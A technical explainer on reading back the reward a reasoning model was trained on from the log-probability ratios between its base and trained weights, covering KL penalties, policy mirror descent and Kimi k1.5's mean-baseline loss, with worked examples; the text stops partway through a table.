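# Reading a reward back from a reasoning model trained in small steps: mirror descent, PPO clipping and clip-higher

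## Policies, log-ratios and what it means to read a reward back

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have used this method to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Developers often publish a model without publishing everything they trained it on. A table in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 26 reasoning-model reports from 2025. Of these, 24 came with downloadable weights, and 14 of those 24 came without the training data.

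Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to any given response. Someone who also has the weights from before reinforcement learning can compare the probabilities before and after. Whether that comparison reveals what the developer rewarded depends on the update rule. For one idealised rule, it reveals the reward up to a couple of unknown constants. Real training recipes resemble that rule to varying degrees.

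### Training on answers that a program can check

Training starts from a prompt. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The model writes a response, including its working, and a short script extracts the final number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, unit tests replace the script. The developer samples several responses to each of many prompts, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats the process, often using the same prompts many times.

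A reward can include more than correctness. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts up to one point if the response exceeds 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). An outsider trying to read the reward back might hope to find extra terms like this length penalty.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that no response has probability exactly zero, because the last layer of the network gives every token a positive probability. The base model is the policy that reinforcement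 learning starts from, even if its developer has already fine-tuned it on written examples.

If a correct response gets reward 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the policy's average reward on a prompt is its success rate p, the probability that it answers correctly. The advantage of a response is its reward minus that average. If p = 0.21, a correct response has advantage 0.79 and a wrong one −0.21.

The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under a later policy to its probability under an earlier one, so it is positive for responses that training made more likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies is the average log-ratio of the first to the second, over responses drawn from the first. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

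### The penalty that many recipes dropped

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method for training chatbots on people's preferences, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence to a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward comes from a second network that imitates human judgements, and a policy that moves far from the reference policy may exploit that network's errors.

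Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a rule-based checker removes the worry. A reward network is accurate only near the text it was trained on, but a rule that compares an answer with 77 works equally well on unusual text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation the reference policy uses. *DAPO* instead argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point.

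Most newer recipes also omit the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* cites GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3, which use no reference policy. Lambert's group tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group set β to zero. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains its verifier model, which grades mathematical proofs, by reinforcement learning without the penalty.

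Some papers still use the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the cause may be specific to its spatial tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty throughout a long run that starts from a model already able to reason, and from time to time replaces the reference policy with a newer one.

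Without the penalty, the usual restraint is a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the previous policy. The previous policy is the one at the start of the update, and it usually also generated the training responses. The most common version of this limit is the ratio clip from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training can collapse without such limits. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested an objective with neither clipping nor any correction for stale responses on Countdown, a number puzzle, and both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps. A sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilised the training. With a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the reward crashed to zero around step 900 in a separate run that used fresh responses for every update.

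So for many current reasoning models, the base model is only the starting point of training and does not appear in the objective.

### One exact step and its inverse

The mathematics is simplest with the penalty present and a perfect optimiser. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where r is the reward and π_ref the reference policy. Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over β:

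π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This operation is an exponential tilt. The normaliser Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) makes the new probabilities sum to one, and its logarithm is the log-partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π = π_opt. The tilted policy π_opt is therefore the unique optimum, and its log-ratio to the reference is the reward divided by β, minus log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt.

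Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) derived this result for general reinforcement learning in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They put a hard bound on the KL divergence, where later work uses a penalty, and the bound's Lagrange multiplier plays the role of β. In their solution, the log-probability of an action changes by a scaled error signal minus a baseline for the current state. If a whole response is treated as a single action that ends the episode, the error signal is the reward minus a constant.

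*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the inverse formula famous. It called β log(π/π_ref) the "implicit" reward of a language model and used it to train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward network. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the same formula for reasoning models with checkable answers.

Lambert notes that this result holds only when the objective includes the KL penalty, so it does not cover every model that developers have trained on checkable answers. Even when there is a penalty, the trained model may not match the formula. With β = 0.0001 and one point for a correct answer, the formula gives a log-ratio gap of 10,000 between correct and wrong responses, and it is hard to believe that any real run gets near that. A penalty this small may stabilise training, but it is very unlikely to determine the final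 probabilities.

Applying the formula to one update at a time is more promising. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the policy that generated the responses as the reference, so the formula doesn't require a penalty for moving away from the base model. Whether a reward can be read back from many such updates combined depends on the update rule.

### Four responses to one prompt

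A small example makes departures from the formula easy to see. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, two correct (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), and the base model's success rate is 0.21. One exact step from the base model with β = 1 has Z = 0.79 + 0.21e ≈ 1.36, and gives:

| Response | Answer | Base probability | Probability after the step | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.69 |
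| B | correct | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.69 |
| C | wrong | 0.70 | 0.514 | −0.31 |
| D | wrong | 0.09 | 0.066 | −0.31 |

The success rate doubles, from 0.21 to 0.42. The base model produces A twenty times as often as B, but both have the same log-ratio because they earned the same reward. Comparing these log-ratios therefore tests whether an update rule produces a faithful tilt. If they differ, the difference comes from the rule and not from the reward.

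The log-ratio gap between A and C is 1, which is the difference in their rewards divided by β. The normaliser cancels because it is the same for every response to the prompt. A smaller β widens the gap, but a faithful tilt cannot raise the log-ratio of the two correct responses above log(1/p), here 1.56, because their combined probability cannot exceed one. Any further widening has to come from the wrong responses becoming less likely.

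### What an observer can hope to recover

Even a perfect tilt does not reveal the scale of the rewards or any constant added to them for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. If the developer had added five points to the reward for every response to the example prompt, right or wrong, the table would be identical. Changing the scale to rewards of 1 and −1 with β = 2 also produces the same table, so an observer cannot tell from the probabilities which scoring the developer used.

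Recovery therefore comes in grades. The weakest grade requires only that, within a prompt, a response that received a higher reward than another also has a higher log-ratio. Quite distorted updates can meet this requirement. For example, if an update doubles the probability of A, raises B by only a tenth, and shrinks C and D by the same factor, the correct responses, A and B, still have higher log-ratios than the wrong ones, C and D.

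The next grade is reward differences up to one scale. Log-ratio gaps must be proportional to reward differences, with the same unknown factor for all pairs of responses and all prompts. The distorted update does not meet this requirement. Its gap is 0.99 between A and C and 0.39 between B and C, so an observer would conclude that B's margin over a wrong answer was about two fifths of A's, when A and B received the same reward. A rule that scales each prompt's rewards by a different factor also fails the requirement, although it preserves the proportions within each prompt.

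Log-ratios alone cannot show whether an answer to a geometry problem earned more reward than an answer to an algebra problem, because the constant log Z(x) varies between prompts. For example, on an easier prompt with a base success rate of 0.9 and β = 1, a correct response has a log-ratio of only 0.07, compared with 0.69 in the table, even though both earn a reward of 1. The log-ratio is smaller because the easy prompt had less room for improvement. More probabilities from the two models will not solve this problem, but outside information can. If the observer knows that wrong answers earn zero on every prompt, they can recover the constant from the log-ratio of a wrong answer, which equals −log Z(x).

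Recovering the actual number of points each response earned requires the scale β as well as the constants. An observer who knows that the scores are 1 and 0 can calculate β from the gap in log-ratios, but already knows most of the reward.

All of this assumes that the observer has exact probabilities from both models. Downloadable weights come close to providing these. But Zhang points out that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights, because of sampling settings, rounding and low-level numerical code. The updates used those mismatched probabilities, and an outsider who runs both models in one clean setup will not see them.

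Yang and colleagues considered ranking a model's answers by their log-ratios but decided against it, because the size of the log-ratio grows with the length of the response and wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones. Under an exact tilt, two responses with equal rewards would have equal log-ratios whatever their lengths. A dependence on length that isn't in the reward therefore means that the trained policy deviates from the exact tilt, perhaps because small errors at each token add up over thousands of tokens.

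## Exact KL steps to the previous policy: how the tilts add up

Policy mirror descent repeats the exact step many times, and each time the penalty ties the new policy to the previous policy instead of the base model. For a prompt x, each update replaces the current policy π_t with the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − (1/η) · KL( π ‖ π_t )

The step size η is one over the penalty coefficient β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty and a larger update. Training starts from π_0 = π_base and ends at π_T after T updates. An outsider usually has only the first and last policies. These two policies are enough to recover the reward up to an unknown scale and unknown constants, as with a single step, if every update is exact, the reward never changed, and every prompt received the same number of updates.

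### From convex optimisation to language models

Mirror descent began as a method for minimising a convex function over a restricted set of points. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) describes each step as a trade-off between a linear approximation of the function and a penalty on the distance from the current point. With ordinary squared distance, the method is projected gradient descent. If the points are probability distributions and the distance is the KL divergence, each step is an exponential tilt. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (Moulin and Neu, 2023) traces the mathematical tools to Martinet (1970), Rockafellar (1976), and Nemirovski and Yudin (1983).

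*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) credits Even-Dar and colleagues (2009) with the original scheme in reinforcement learning. They assumed a problem small enough to write out as a table, known dynamics, and rewards that an adversary could choose. *POLITEX*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), adapted the scheme to problems where the learner has to estimate the value of each action. Each policy gives an action a probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of all earlier estimates of its value. A language model trained by exact steps likewise depends on the whole history of scores.

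Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, summarise the theory that followed. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) developed a general account of regularised decision problems. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020) analysed the update that maximises the advantage minus a KL penalty to the current policy, and Xiao (2022) and Lan (2023) proved faster convergence rates. Tomar and colleagues turned the update into an algorithm for neural networks and tested it on simulated control tasks. Xu and colleagues write the same update for language models, treating a whole response as a single action.

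### Adding up the updates

Taking the logarithm of one exact update gives

log π_{t+1}(y | x) = log π_t(y | x) + η r(x, y) − log Z_t(x)

where Z_t(x) is the normaliser for that update. The next update starts from π_{t+1} and adds another η r(x, y), and so on. When all T equations are added together, every intermediate policy appears once on each side and cancels:

log π_T(y | x) − log π_base(y | x) = Tη r(x, y) − Σ_t log Z_t(x)

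The sum of the log-normalisers depends on the prompt but not on the response. The final policy is therefore

π_T(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp( Tη r(x, y) )

One exact step with a step size of Tη would produce the same tilt. The log-ratio gap between two responses to the same prompt is Tη times the difference in their rewards.

Most recipes use advantages instead of raw rewards, and the average reward they subtract changes as the policy improves. This doesn't affect an exact update, because the average is the same for every response to a prompt and the normaliser absorbs it. In the first update of the four-response example, a correct response has advantage 0.79 and a wrong one −0.21. If η = 0.5, the success rate is about 0.96 by the start of the tenth update, and the advantages are 0.04 and −0.96. The difference between the two advantages is exactly 1 in both cases, so each update adds 0.5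 to the log-ratio gap.

Ten such updates give:

| Updates so far | Success rate | Log-ratio, correct | Log-ratio, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.29 | −1.21 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 1.54 | −3.46 | 5 |

Two updates with η = 0.5 give the same result as the single step with β = 1 from the earlier table. The gap between the log-ratios of correct and wrong responses keeps growing at the same pace even when the success rate has almost stopped rising. By the tenth update, the log-ratio of the correct responses has nearly reached its ceiling of 1.56. Between updates 5 and 10, it rises by only 0.24 while that of the wrong responses falls by 2.26, so looking only at correct responses would miss most of the change.

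The total tilt equals that of one exact step of size Tη from the base model, so π_T maximises average reward minus 1/(Tη) times the KL divergence to the base model. This penalty comes from taking limited steps and stopping after T of them, not from a term in the objective, and it weakens as training continues. In the example, each update has a penalty coefficient of 2 to the previous policy, and the ten together act like a coefficient of 0.2 to the base model.

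Moulin and Neu prove a more general version, in which the scores can differ between updates. The final policy maximises the sum of the scores minus 1/η times the KL divergence to the initial policy. Dividing by T gives the average score with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/(Tη). So if the updates were exact, a developer who drops the KL penalty to the base model, as many now do, would still get a policy that is optimal for an objective with such a penalty.

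### What the first and last models cannot reveal

The observer can recover only the total tilt from the first and last models, even if the updates and probabilities are exact. Ten updates with η = 0.5, a hundred with η = 0.05 and one with η = 5 all lead to the same policy. The observer cannot separate the number of updates from their size, or either of them from the scale of the reward.

If the reward stays the same, the step size can change during training, because the step sizes affect the final policy only through their sum. For example, Tomar and colleagues reduce the step size linearly from 1 towards 0. With ten updates, the steps are 1, 0.9, 0.8, down to 0.1, and they add up to 5.5. Ten equal steps of 0.55 would give the same final policy.

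The step-size schedule matters more if the reward changes too. The log-ratio then contains the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the step size used for that update. Under the declining schedule, the first update's reward counts ten times as much as the last one's.

Suppose that B and C are long responses, and that the developer rewards only correctness for six updates, then also subtracts half a point from long responses for the last four. With η = 0.5 throughout, the totals are 5 for A, 4 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D, apart from the constant for the prompt. A penalty of 0.2 points in all ten updates would give the same totals. The observer can learn that training discouraged length, and by how much relative to correctness, but not when the penalty began or how large it was in any one update.

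Rewards can also cancel. If a developer rewards flattery for three updates, notices the problem and penalises it equally for the next three, comparing the first and last checkpoints reveals neither decision. The observer would need a checkpoint from the middle of training. The log-ratio between two consecutive checkpoints contains only the rewards from the updates between them, so a full set of checkpoints would reveal such reversals.

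The derivation also assumes that every update covers every prompt. In practice, each update uses a batch of prompts, and some prompts come up more often than others. If updates to one prompt left all the others unchanged, a prompt used n times would accumulate a tilt of nη times the reward, so there would no longer be one scale for all prompts. With η = 0.5, for example, the tilts of correct and wrong responses would differ by 5 on a prompt used ten times and by 2 on a prompt used four times, even though a correct answer earned one point on both.

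In a neural network, updates on one prompt also change the responses to others, so even the visit counts would not give the exact scales. A prompt the developer never used may still have a sizeable log-ratio gap, because the model generalised from similar prompts.

An observer who knows how many points correctness earns can adjust for this by calculating each prompt's scale from two responses that differ only in correctness. The observer can then use that scale to measure other terms, such as a length penalty. This works for mathematics problems with known answers, but it is much harder for open-ended prompts, where the observer may not know any part of the reward in advance.

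An exact update needs a reward for every possible response, but the developer can score only the responses that the policy generates. B has a base probability of 0.01, so 16 samples from the base model have an 85% chance of missing it. The observer can still calculate B's log-ratio, because both models give it a probability. But if the developer never scored B, that log-ratio comes from how the network generalised from other responses, and it may be a good or bad guess at the reward B would have earned.

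### When the updates are only approximately exact

Xu and colleagues point out that exact updates are infeasible for language models. An exact update requires computing the normaliser, a sum over every possible response, and adjusting each response's probability separately. A network with shared weights generally cannot make these adjustments independently.

Huang and colleagues study a simplified model that keeps a fixed set of features for each response and trains only one weight per feature. They show that this model can make the exact update if and only if the reward is a weighted sum of those features, plus any constant for the prompt. Each update then adds the same vector to the weights, and T updates add T times that vector, so the reward can be read from the weights as easily as from the probabilities. With any other reward, the log-ratio can contain only what the features can express.

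In practice, developers approximate the update with gradient steps. Tomar and colleagues show that one step is not enough. At the start of an update, the new policy equals the previous one, so the gradient of the KL divergence between them is zero. The penalty has no effect until the policy has moved, which makes a single step the same as plain policy gradient. Tomar and colleagues therefore take several steps per update. According to Huang and colleagues, language-model recipes commonly take one to four steps, and some omit the penalty.

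Huang and colleagues ask how accurate the updates must be for training to succeed. Their framework, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, resets the reference policy to the latest policy before each update and allows any method that comes close to the exact tilt. The guarantees depend on C_base, the average number of base-model samples needed to find an optimal response. In the example, C_base is 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

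With exact updates, the final policy's average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

log C_base / (ηT)

The proof is short for a single prompt. Each update raises the log-probability of the optimal responses by at least η times the shortfall that remains after it. That log-probability starts at −log C_base and cannot rise above zero, so the T shortfalls add up to at most log C_base / η. The shortfall never increases, so the last one is no larger than the average, which is at most log C_base / (ηT). In the example, the bound is 0.31 and the true shortfall is 0.025. The bound is loose because it must also hold for harder cases, such as a second-best response that earns almost as much as the best one and is far more common.

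For approximate updates, Huang and colleagues require the KL divergence from each new policy to its exact target to be at most

1 / ( 64 · C_base · T² · log(eT) )

The final shortfall is then at most log(2C_base)/(ηT), which is nearly the exact rate. On most prompts, every policy in the run also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model. Plain policy gradient lacks this guarantee and can make optimal responses extremely rare partway through training.

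The tolerance is strict, at about 0.00001 per update in the example with ten updates, and doubling the number of updates cuts it to less than a quarter. If the updates stay within the tolerance, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.45. With ten updates, its guarantee about optimal responses covers at least 72% of prompts.

This theorem is about reward and about how often the policy finds optimal responses. Inversion needs something else, an accurate log-ratio for each response that the observer wants to examine. Let e_t(y) be the error in update t, meaning the logarithm of the probability that y actually received divided by the probability it should have received. Each update starts from the actual previous policy, errors included, so the errors add up in the same way as the rewards:

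log π_T(y | x) − log π_base(y | x) = Tη r(x, y) + Σ_t e_t(y) − (a constant for the prompt)

Independent random errors partly cancel over a long run while the reward term keeps growing, but systematic errors do not cancel. If every update raises B relative to wrong answers by only four fifths of the correct amount, B's final gap is 4 instead of 5, and after a hundred updates it is 40 instead of 50. The observer would underestimate B's reward by one fifth however long training lasted.

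The KL tolerance puts no useful limit on e_t(y) for a rare response, because the KL divergence weights each error by the response's probability. Suppose the example has a fifth response that is correct and has a base probability of one in a million. If a faulty optimiser gives it a hundredth of the probability it should have in the first update, the error uses only about a seventh of the tolerance. The same error in a later update uses even less of it, because the response is rarer by then.

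After ten updates, the response's log-ratio is 46 too low. It is 41 below the log-ratios of the wrong answers, when it should be 5 above them. An observer would conclude that the developer had punished the response severely, although it earned the full reward every time. The policy's average reward would hardly change, and the theorem would still apply.

A reasoning model's responses are typically far rarer than one in a million. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Every individual chain of reasoning is so rare that the KL tolerance allows almost any error in its log-ratio.

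The tolerance does limit the average error over the responses that the new policy generates. By a standard inequality, that average is at most about 0.0045 per update in the example, compared with an intended gap of 0.5. Averaging the log-ratio over many sampled responses is therefore safer than relying on one hand-picked response. Some large errors can remain even when the samples come from the final model, because a response that is common at the end may have been rare, and subject to large errors, near the start.

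Huang and colleagues prove a second theorem that is closer to what inversion requires. It bounds the average squared error of the log-ratios themselves, over responses from the previous policy, after subtracting each prompt's average. In the example, the typical error per update is at most about 0.012. The bound becomes stricter if any single response has a very large error. But it is still a bound on an average, and the faulty treatment of the one-in-a-million response narrowly satisfies it too.

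## Kimi k1.5: fitting log-ratios to rewards with a mean baseline

In January 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the training recipe for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) reports a score of 77.5 on AIME, a school mathematics competition, matching OpenAI's o1. Each iteration of the recipe starts from the same problem as policy mirror descent, with the previous policy as the reference. It then replaces the log-partition function, which is hard to estimate, with the average reward of a few sampled responses. As a result, the new policy is no longer an exponential tilt of the previous one. Its log-ratios still rank the responses to a prompt correctly, but their size depends on how often the model already solved that prompt.

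### From the exact step to a squared loss

Du and colleagues write τ for the coefficient of the KL penalty to the current policy π_t, which is the same quantity as 1/η. The exact step then satisfies, for every response,

τ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − τ log Z_t(x)

Du and colleagues turn this equation into a regression. They sample k responses from π_t and adjust the weights to minimise the squared difference between the equation's two sides. The equation holds for all responses, so the trainer can take several gradient steps on the same batch without correcting for changes in the policy since it generated that batch.

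The loss needs a value for τ log Z_t(x). One option is to average exp(r/τ) over the k samples and take the logarithm. Du and colleagues found that the plain average reward r̄ also works well, and they point out that τ log Z_t approaches the expected reward as τ grows. The loss is then the average over the samples of

( r(x, y) − r̄ − τ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) )²

Moving downhill on this loss changes the weights in the direction

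(r − r̄) ∇log π(y | x) − (τ/2) ∇( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) )²

again averaged over the samples. The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes better-than-average responses more likely. The second part pulls every log-ratio back towards zero. It vanishes at the start of an iteration, when the two policies are the same, and grows as they separate.

After each batch, the new policy becomes the reference for the next batch. Because this changes the optimisation problem, Du and colleagues also reset the optimiser, which would otherwise carry over running averages of old gradients.

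### Length rewards, curricula and temporary bonuses

Du and colleagues noticed that Kimi k1.5's responses became very long during training, so they added a length reward to the reward for correctness. Among the responses sampled for a prompt, the shortest correct one gets up to +0.5 and the longest gets −0.5, with the others in between. These values are then multiplied by a weight. Wrong responses can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short.

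The length reward for a response depends on the other samples in its group. A 5,000-token solution earns a bonus if the others are longer and a penalty if they are shorter, so the reward for the same text changes as the model's typical length changes. An observer could at best recover an average over all the groups in which a similar response might have appeared. Du and colleagues also left the length reward out of the first phase of training because it slowed early learning, so its total weight depends on when they switched it on.

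Du and colleagues also moved from easier to harder problems during training, and sampled each problem in proportion to one minus its success rate. A problem the model solves half the time therefore comes up five times as often as one it solves 90% of the time, which adds to the uncertainty about how many updates each prompt received.

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a later Moonshot model learns to divide a task among several sub-agents. During training, it earns one bonus for starting sub-agents and another when they finish their subtasks. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end so that the final policy optimises only the quality of the result. Under exact updates, though, the log-ratio to the base model would still include the earlier bonuses, and an observer could easily mistake them for part of the developer's final objective.

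### Which systems kept the loss

Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model on which K2.5 builds, kept the k1.5 loss, including the mean baseline and the moving reference. It added a second loss on hand-picked text to stop the model forgetting useful material. That loss raises the probability of similar text without any reward, so we could not tell from the log-ratio alone whether an increase came from the reward or from the added loss.

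*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of squared loss in an algorithm called OAPL. Its reference is the copy of the policy that generates responses, which is updated only occasionally. This copy lagged behind the policy being trained by up to 50 training steps in the main mathematics experiments, up to 100 in a further mathematics run, and about 400 in the programming experiments. OAPL matched DeepCoder, an existing coding model, after about 200,000 sampled responses, while DeepCoder's own training used about 650,000.

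OAPL computes its baseline from the formula for the log-partition function, but with a different penalty coefficient from the one in the loss. Ritter and colleagues use 1 in the baseline and 0.001 in the loss. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of 0.21, this gives a baseline of about 0.31. That is much closer to Kimi's baseline, the mean reward of 0.21, than to 0.998, the exact value for the coefficient in the loss.

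*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, trains a document-search agent with OAPL and also keeps the two coefficients separate. It runs at most three iterations and replaces the reference with the latest policy between them. It drops questions that the model always or never answers correctly, so they contribute nothing directly to the log-ratios.

### The policy that minimises the loss

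With the mean baseline, no policy can bring the loss to zero. For the prompt with a success rate of 0.21, with τ = 0.1, a zero loss would require log-ratios of 7.9 for correct responses and −2.1 for wrong ones. A log-ratio of 7.9 multiplies a probability by about 2,700, so the correct responses would have a combined probability of 566, but a probability can't exceed 1.

Huang and colleagues show what the loss trades off. Averaged over responses from the previous policy, it equals

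(error in the centred log-ratios) + τ² · KL( π_t ‖ π )²

The first term compares the log-ratios, with their mean subtracted and multiplied by τ, to the advantages, and is zero for the exact step. The second term penalises any movement away from the previous policy. It arises because the mean square of a quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, and the mean log-ratio over the previous policy's responses is −KL(π_t ‖ π).

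In the example, the loss is 0.17 for a policy that doesn't move and 0.40 for the exact mirror-descent step, so the exact step scores worse than no step. The minimum loss is about 0.09, at a policy that raises the success rate to 0.92. The exact step would have raised it to 0.9998.

Xu and colleagues found the minimiser in closed form. Let Δ be a response's advantage under the previous policy, and let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. Then

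ρ = exp( Δ/τ − W( (λ/τ²) · exp(Δ/τ) ) )

where W is the Lambert W function, defined by W(z)·exp(W(z)) = z, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the exact step, the quantity subtracted from Δ/τ is the same for every response to the prompt. Here it is larger for responses with higher advantages, so the best responses gain less.

The same policy also solves a different regularised problem exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that it maximises

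average reward − τ · KL( π ‖ π_t ) − (λ/2τ) · χ²( π ‖ π_t )

The χ² divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² over responses from the previous policy, so it grows quickly when any sizeable group of responses gains a lot of probability. Its coefficient changes automatically during training. For rewards of 1 and 0, λ/τ approaches p(1 − p) as τ shrinks, so the penalty remains substantial even when τ is close to zero.

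For small τ, Xu and colleagues give simple approximations:

| | Exact step | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, correct response | 1/p − ((1 − p)/p²) · exp(−1/τ) | 1/p − ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−p/τ) |
| ρ, wrong response | (1/p) · exp(−1/τ) | exp(−p/τ) |

Both rules bring the correct responses close to their ceiling of 1/p, but they differ much more on the wrong responses. The exact log-ratio gap is 1/τ, while the mean-baseline gap is about p/τ + log(1/p). With τ = 0.1 and p = 0.21, the exact gap is 10 and the mean-baseline gap is 3.7.

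These results describe a policy that minimises the loss over all possible responses, but a real run trains on only a few samples. A single chain of reasoning is so improbable that a network could easily multiply its probability by 2,700 if it memorised that text and barely changed the probabilities of similar responses. The sampled responses would then show close to the full gap of 10, and new ones would not. Outsiders rarely have the training samples, although Ritter and colleagues released theirs for the programming experiments.

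### Why a developer might prefer the mean

The estimated log-partition function varies widely when correct answers are rare. With p = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, log Z is 5.4, but its estimate from 16 samples is 0 if none is correct and 7.2 if one is. The mean baseline, divided by τ to put it on the same scale, rises only from 0 to 0.6. Xu and colleagues show that the estimate of log Z needs on the order of 1/p samples to become reliable, or about 100 here.

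They compared the two baselines on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. Each batch contained 512 problems with 16 responses each, and supplied 16 gradient steps. They also tested GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, which divides the advantages on each prompt by the standard deviation of the rewards. Scores are the average percentage correct on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 32 attempts per problem:

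| Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Policy gradient, fresh responses for every step | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean baseline, τ = 0.005 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean baseline, τ = 0.01 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean baseline, τ = 0.02 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | GRPO | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mean baseline, τ = 0.01 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mean baseline, τ = 0.1 | 44.0 |

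The scores for the smaller model don't follow any clear pattern in τ, so small differences between settings probably mean little. The lead over GRPO on the larger model is harder to attribute to chance. It may be due as much to how GRPO handles stale data as to the mean baseline, because GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, also scored 44.0 on that model. The mean baseline was about 4.6 times as fast as policy gradient with fresh responses, because generating large batches is more efficient.

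Using the estimated log-partition function as the baseline would make the reward easiest to read back, but training with it was very unstable and could collapse even at a much larger τ.

Xu and colleagues also recorded the lowest log-ratios within each update. The mean baseline lowered probabilities less than the estimated log-partition function did, but it lowered them more as accuracy improved. This fits the factor exp(−p/τ) and is the best evidence that the dependence on the success rate appears in real networks.

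Huang and colleagues analyse KimiPO, a stylised version of the recipe, in their simplified model with fixed features. KimiPO uses plain gradient descent instead of Kimi K2's optimiser and computes the baseline from separate responses. They prove that the number of samples and gradient steps KimiPO needs to reach a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with C_base.

In this analysis, the mean baseline introduces a bias, and KimiPO needs a larger τ, and therefore more iterations, to keep it under control. Halving the allowed shortfall in reward multiplies the bound on gradient steps by about 11, compared with 8 for a method that uses an explicit KL penalty. KimiPO's advantage is that its loss is convex in the simplified model, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

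A different squared loss would avoid the bias. Huang and colleagues also study a version of Rebel, an algorithm that compares two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. The log-partition function cancels, and the exact tilt is the unique minimiser. If developers trained this way and the optimiser found that minimiser, the rewards would add up as in exact mirror descent.

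### Undoing one update

Anyone with the policies from before and after a single mean-baseline update can correct for the distortion. At the minimum of the loss, every response satisfies

Δ/τ = log ρ + (λ/τ²) · ρ

The right-hand side increases with ρ, so of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward always has the higher log-ratio. The weakest grade of recovery is therefore still possible.

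The observer can also work out λ/τ² without knowing τ. Averaged over the previous policy's responses, Δ is zero and ρ is one, so

λ/τ² = −(average of log ρ) = KL( π_t ‖ π_{t+1} )

An observer can estimate this divergence by sampling responses from the earlier policy and comparing their probabilities under the two models. Adding KL · ρ to each log-ratio then gives the advantage divided by τ.

Suppose the developer gives A one point, gives B only half a point because it is long, and gives C and D nothing. With τ = 0.1, one update produces a KL divergence of 1.44 and these values:

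| Response | Reward | ρ | log ρ | 1.44 · ρ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
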